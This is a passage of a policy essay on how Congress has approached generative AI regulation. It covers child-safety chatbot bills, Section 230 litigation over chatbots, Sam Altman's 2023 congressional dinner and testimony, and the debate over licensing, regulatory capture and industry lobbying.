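The House went further by passing a bill, the KIDS Act, but it would require less of companies. The vote on 29 June was 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and parental controls for chatbots, among other services. Blumenthal and Blackburn opposed it because they wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their Kids Online Safety Act would put that duty on social media platforms. In May 2023, Blumenthal had cited that act as an attempt to repair Congress's earlier failure.

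The Senate Commerce Committee approved that act unanimously on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee's package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" so that parents could manage how their children use chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, Bloomberg). The two chambers still had to agree on a text. The duty of care is a serious obstacle, because opponents think it may violate the First Amendment and supporters think the bill is too weak without it.

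Some critics think lawmakers have learned the wrong lesson from social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argued that many chatbot bills copy measures that didn't work for social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warned about conflicting rules from the states, which had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills.

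Ambrose's point about copying is good and follows from Altman's distinction. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is a different problem from a feed that shows the teenager other people's posts, and may need a different fix. But the GUARD Act's disclosure rule does address a problem specific to chatbots, since users can mistake one for a friend or a therapist.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in September 2026 that would also extend the duty of care to AI companies in general, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

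### Does Section 230 cover generative AI?

Congress has not answered this question, since the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did not pass. Courts have made more progress on it but had not settled it as of July 2026.

Early signs indicated that Section 230 would not protect chatbots. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during oral arguments in 2023, GZERO Media noted, though his remark was not a ruling. The two former House members who wrote Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, also opposed extending it to chatbots, according to the Brown Political Review.

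Since then, many plaintiffs have avoided the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from a law firm, found that many of the first lawsuits over chatbots rested on legal theories that didn't depend on Section 230, such as product liability. Wondrasek, writing for a software company, describes the decision in Megan Garcia's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as the first federal ruling to treat a chatbot's output as the company's own product. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death.

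Where Section 230 does come up, judges have become more reluctant to dismiss cases under it before either side has gathered much evidence. That was the conclusion of an article on recent generative AI decisions that Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarized in July. Plaintiffs whose cases survive this stage can demand internal documents and may get a settlement, though they could still lose.

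The hardest cases fall between Marcus's two categories. In *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal court in California considered ads that included advertisers' own content but that Meta's generative AI tools had helped to enhance or revise. The court asked whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its protection, but it set no fixed rule and called this a question of fact, according to Crowell & Moring, another law firm. Similar questions could come up when a chatbot summarizes a defamatory web page or polishes a lie that its user wrote.

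Social media companies have lost some of their legal protection. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed a child's mental health, and in April the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar suit against Meta go ahead despite Section 230, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reported. These cases concern how the companies designed their products, not what users posted. Plaintiffs could make the same argument against a chatbot's developer, even if a court decides that Section 230 protects some of what the chatbot writes.

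## Did Congress rely too much on the industry it meant to regulate?

Many members of Congress learned about generative AI from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a company they were thinking of regulating. On 15 May 2023, the evening before his Senate testimony, Altman spoke to about 60 House members from both parties over dinner at the Capitol. His hosts were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker of the House that October.

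Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu found the results convincing. Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, quoted someone in the room who called the members "riveted." Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, citing CNBC's story on the dinner, said Altman had won rave reviews from experienced legislators.

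House leaders saw Altman's visit as part of educating members about AI, and he wasn't the only teacher. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) reported that House leaders had already arranged an AI briefing for all members in April, given by two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The dinner was one of many meetings. By early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, The New York Times reported. In January he had previewed GPT-4, two months before its release, at an off-the-record breakfast. After testifying on 16 May, he briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee, then had dinner with more than a dozen senators. Altman seems to have done much of this work himself. OpenAI's policy team was small, and in July the company was still looking for a chief congressional lobbyist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants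 to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*.

### The reception in the Senate

The senators were unusually warm to Altman at the May 2023 hearing. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Booker called Altman "Sam" and said their earlier conversations had led him to believe in Altman's values. Blumenthal had also met privately with OpenAI and IBM, and thanked both companies for "helping to guide what we're going to do," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

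The best-known exchange came after Altman described to Kennedy his plan for a licensing agency. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether other people would be, and Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations.

Kennedy may have been joking when he offered Altman the job, but Altman's offer to recommend candidates is more troubling. An agency whose first officials came from OpenAI's list would have had a hard time looking independent of OpenAI. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in the company, but OpenAI would still have had a strong interest in who ran the agency.

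Congress had to threaten subpoenas before Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google would testify, while Altman was eager to. A Washington Post reporter quoted by Quartz found his session "much less combative" than those executives' first hearings.

Timing probably helped Altman more than his call for regulation did. Fung thought he did better than Zuckerberg mainly because he asked for regulation and convinced lawmakers that he meant it, but Zuckerberg had also called for regulation at his first hearing, in 2018, and that hearing was tense, as MediaWell pointed out. Zuckerberg testified after years of complaints about Facebook, while ChatGPT was less than six months old when Altman testified and hadn't yet caused a major scandal. Axios (2023) called Altman's hearing a "honeymoon phase" and warned that lawmakers might change their tone once the effects of AI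 became clearer.

A few senators did press Altman. Blackburn asked him to commit to not training models on songwriters' copyrighted work without consent. He replied that OpenAI's music generator was only a research release and later said that creators should benefit from the technology, but he never made the commitment. Hawley told The New York Times afterward that it was nice of Altman to testify, but added, "I don't think we ought to be too laudatory of his company just yet."

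### The critics' case

CNBC followed up on 19 May with a story about experts who wanted Congress to hear more diverse voices on AI regulation. They warned that learning about the technology from a leading industry executive could unduly sway the rules, according to the summary in DP Tribune's *After OpenAI hearing, A.I. experts urge Congress to listen* (2023).

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar argument about private access. The institute is a research group critical of the power of large tech companies, and West had advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI. She thought the friendly hearing showed how effective intimate events like the dinner were. She also thought executives were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. She objected to that idea, calling it "a convenient narrative" because it moves responsibility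 from elected officials to the companies that benefit.

The dinner can't explain much of the senators' warmth toward Altman, because the guests were House members. But West's broader point still holds, since Blumenthal and Booker had both met Altman privately before questioning him in public.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the demonstration at the dinner, telling Fung that the head of a company facing regulation had been allowed to put on "a magic show" for the regulators. A demonstration is a poor way to learn about a product's failures when the presenter picks the prompts. The next day, Klobuchar described the fake polling place that ChatGPT had given her staff. That example was probably more useful than the post office speech for writing a law.

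Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the Los Angeles Times that warnings about AI ending humanity could draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms. Her concern seems less applicable to the May hearing, since Altman himself noted near the end that the participants had mostly discussed current risks.

### Would a license have protected OpenAI?

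The economic objection is that a license can protect the companies that already have one. Samuel Crombie, a technology founder, and Jack Nicastro, who worked for a free-market foundation, made this case on Econlib, an economics website. A company can keep its profits high either by continually improving its product, which is expensive, or by persuading the government to keep competitors out. They thought Altman was attempting the second. They argued that the cost of chips and staff already made it difficult to enter the market, and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible."

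Their point about costs partly undermines their conclusion. If a new company already has to spend tens of millions of dollars to train a competitive model, the paperwork for a license adds relatively little. Delay and official discretion would be more serious barriers. A startup could run out of money while waiting for approval, or fail a test officials had designed around OpenAI's methods.

Marcus raised regulatory capture at the hearing when Welch asked about the perils of an agency. He described a kind of "greenwashing", in which the government appears to act but does nothing except impose rules so burdensome that only big companies can comply. Blumenthal also warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger."

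An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast-moving technology, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three applied to AI in 2023. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep out competitors. It also warns that other established groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

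Altman's reply was his plan to spare small companies and open-source developers. Just before Marcus's warning, Altman had told Welch that regulation risked imposing a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't."

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A threshold based on capabilities would spare a small company only as long as its models stayed well behind OpenAI's. The startups most likely to threaten OpenAI would be the ones that needed a license. OpenAI therefore shouldn't have had much say over the tests, but this isn't a reason to reject licensing, since a startup's model can also be dangerous.

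Some evidence also suggests that Altman's support for regulation in 2023 wasn't simply a new business strategy. In 2015, when OpenAI was new and had no products, he wrote that governments should regulate the most powerful AI. He also wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys," which leaves open who decides who belongs in each group.

### Who else did Congress hear from?

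The May panel included a critic, Marcus, whose testimony changed what the senators heard. Blumenthal asked Altman for his "biggest nightmare" and suggested that it might be job losses, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman said only after this that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world." Marcus also said that OpenAI had become "largely beholden to Microsoft" and that big technology companies were in effect asking the public to trust them.

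Still, Marcus was one witness beside two company executives, and he later vouched for Altman's sincerity. Apparently no one at the dinner filled his role. The printed hearing record does contain letters from others, including the advocacy group Public Knowledge and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, but letters don't let senators ask follow-up questions.

The balance varied a lot over the rest of the year. At the subcommittee's July hearing, the academics Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both leading AI researchers, testified with one executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). The witnesses in September were a law professor and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* noted that 13 of the 22 reported attendees at Schumer's first closed forum were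 technology chief executives. The complaint about a lack of diverse voices therefore fits the forum better than the hearings.

Lawmakers' best defense was that they needed to learn from somebody. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't think we're in a position to know what to do." She wanted Congress to understand the technology before it did "something stupid." Companies also knew things that outsiders didn't. For example, OpenAI hadn't disclosed what data it used to train GPT-4, so no professor could have told Congress.

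Universities struggled to keep up even with what was public. Asu Ozdaglar, head of MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, said in a 2024 Associated Press story that academics lacked the computing resources companies had (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). Her MIT colleague Max Tegmark compared competing with the lobbyists to explaining something from the front row of a heavy metal concert.

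I think Congress therefore had to talk to Altman, but it didn't have to do so in private or without someone there to challenge him.

### Did the access change policy?

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from 2022, ABC News reported. In the first quarter of 2023 alone, 123 organizations that lobbied on AI spent $94 million on federal lobbying, though that total includes their lobbying on other issues.

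Lofgren said that no technology company had lobbied her on what to do about AI, and that she hadn't heard of any lobbying her colleagues. This could be true even if the industry had a lot of influence, because lobbyists described their main work as education. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said this builds trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill." His group is worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so companies weren't the only ones using this method.

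Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press in 2024 that the industry's campaign had succeeded, citing the fact that no bill to regulate AI had moved. This is weak evidence because Congress had also failed to pass a national privacy law, even though many companies supported one in principle, as Axios' *AI leaders* noted after the May hearing. Durbin was pessimistic for the same reason. "It will be amazing if we do something," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*.

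The companies also disagreed with each other, so it is unclear what success would have meant. Altman didn't get his licensing agency. IBM didn't get its rules for risky uses either, though witnesses at later hearings routinely recommended IBM's approach, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. By 2024 most AI lobbyists were trying to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown, nearly the opposite of Altman's message to the Senate.

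The industry's access to lawmakers may have had more effect on what they proposed. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework resembled Altman's plan, and Blumenthal had spoken with him privately. But the framework also backed private lawsuits, which were Hawley's idea, and Bennet had introduced his bill for a new agency before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers also influenced Altman, who endorsed Blumenthal's idea of "nutrition labels" for AI systems when the senator raised it.

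The industry's presence in Washington has since grown much larger. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). AI companies still struggle to get laws passed. In June, they were pressing Congress to address differing state AI laws, but Semafor reported that they were probably too late for a bill that year.

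AI companies may have had more success at the White House than in Congress. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, says OpenAI backed and collaborated on the June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary review of new models. If so, this is a clearer case of a company shaping policy than anything known to have come from Altman's dinner with House members.
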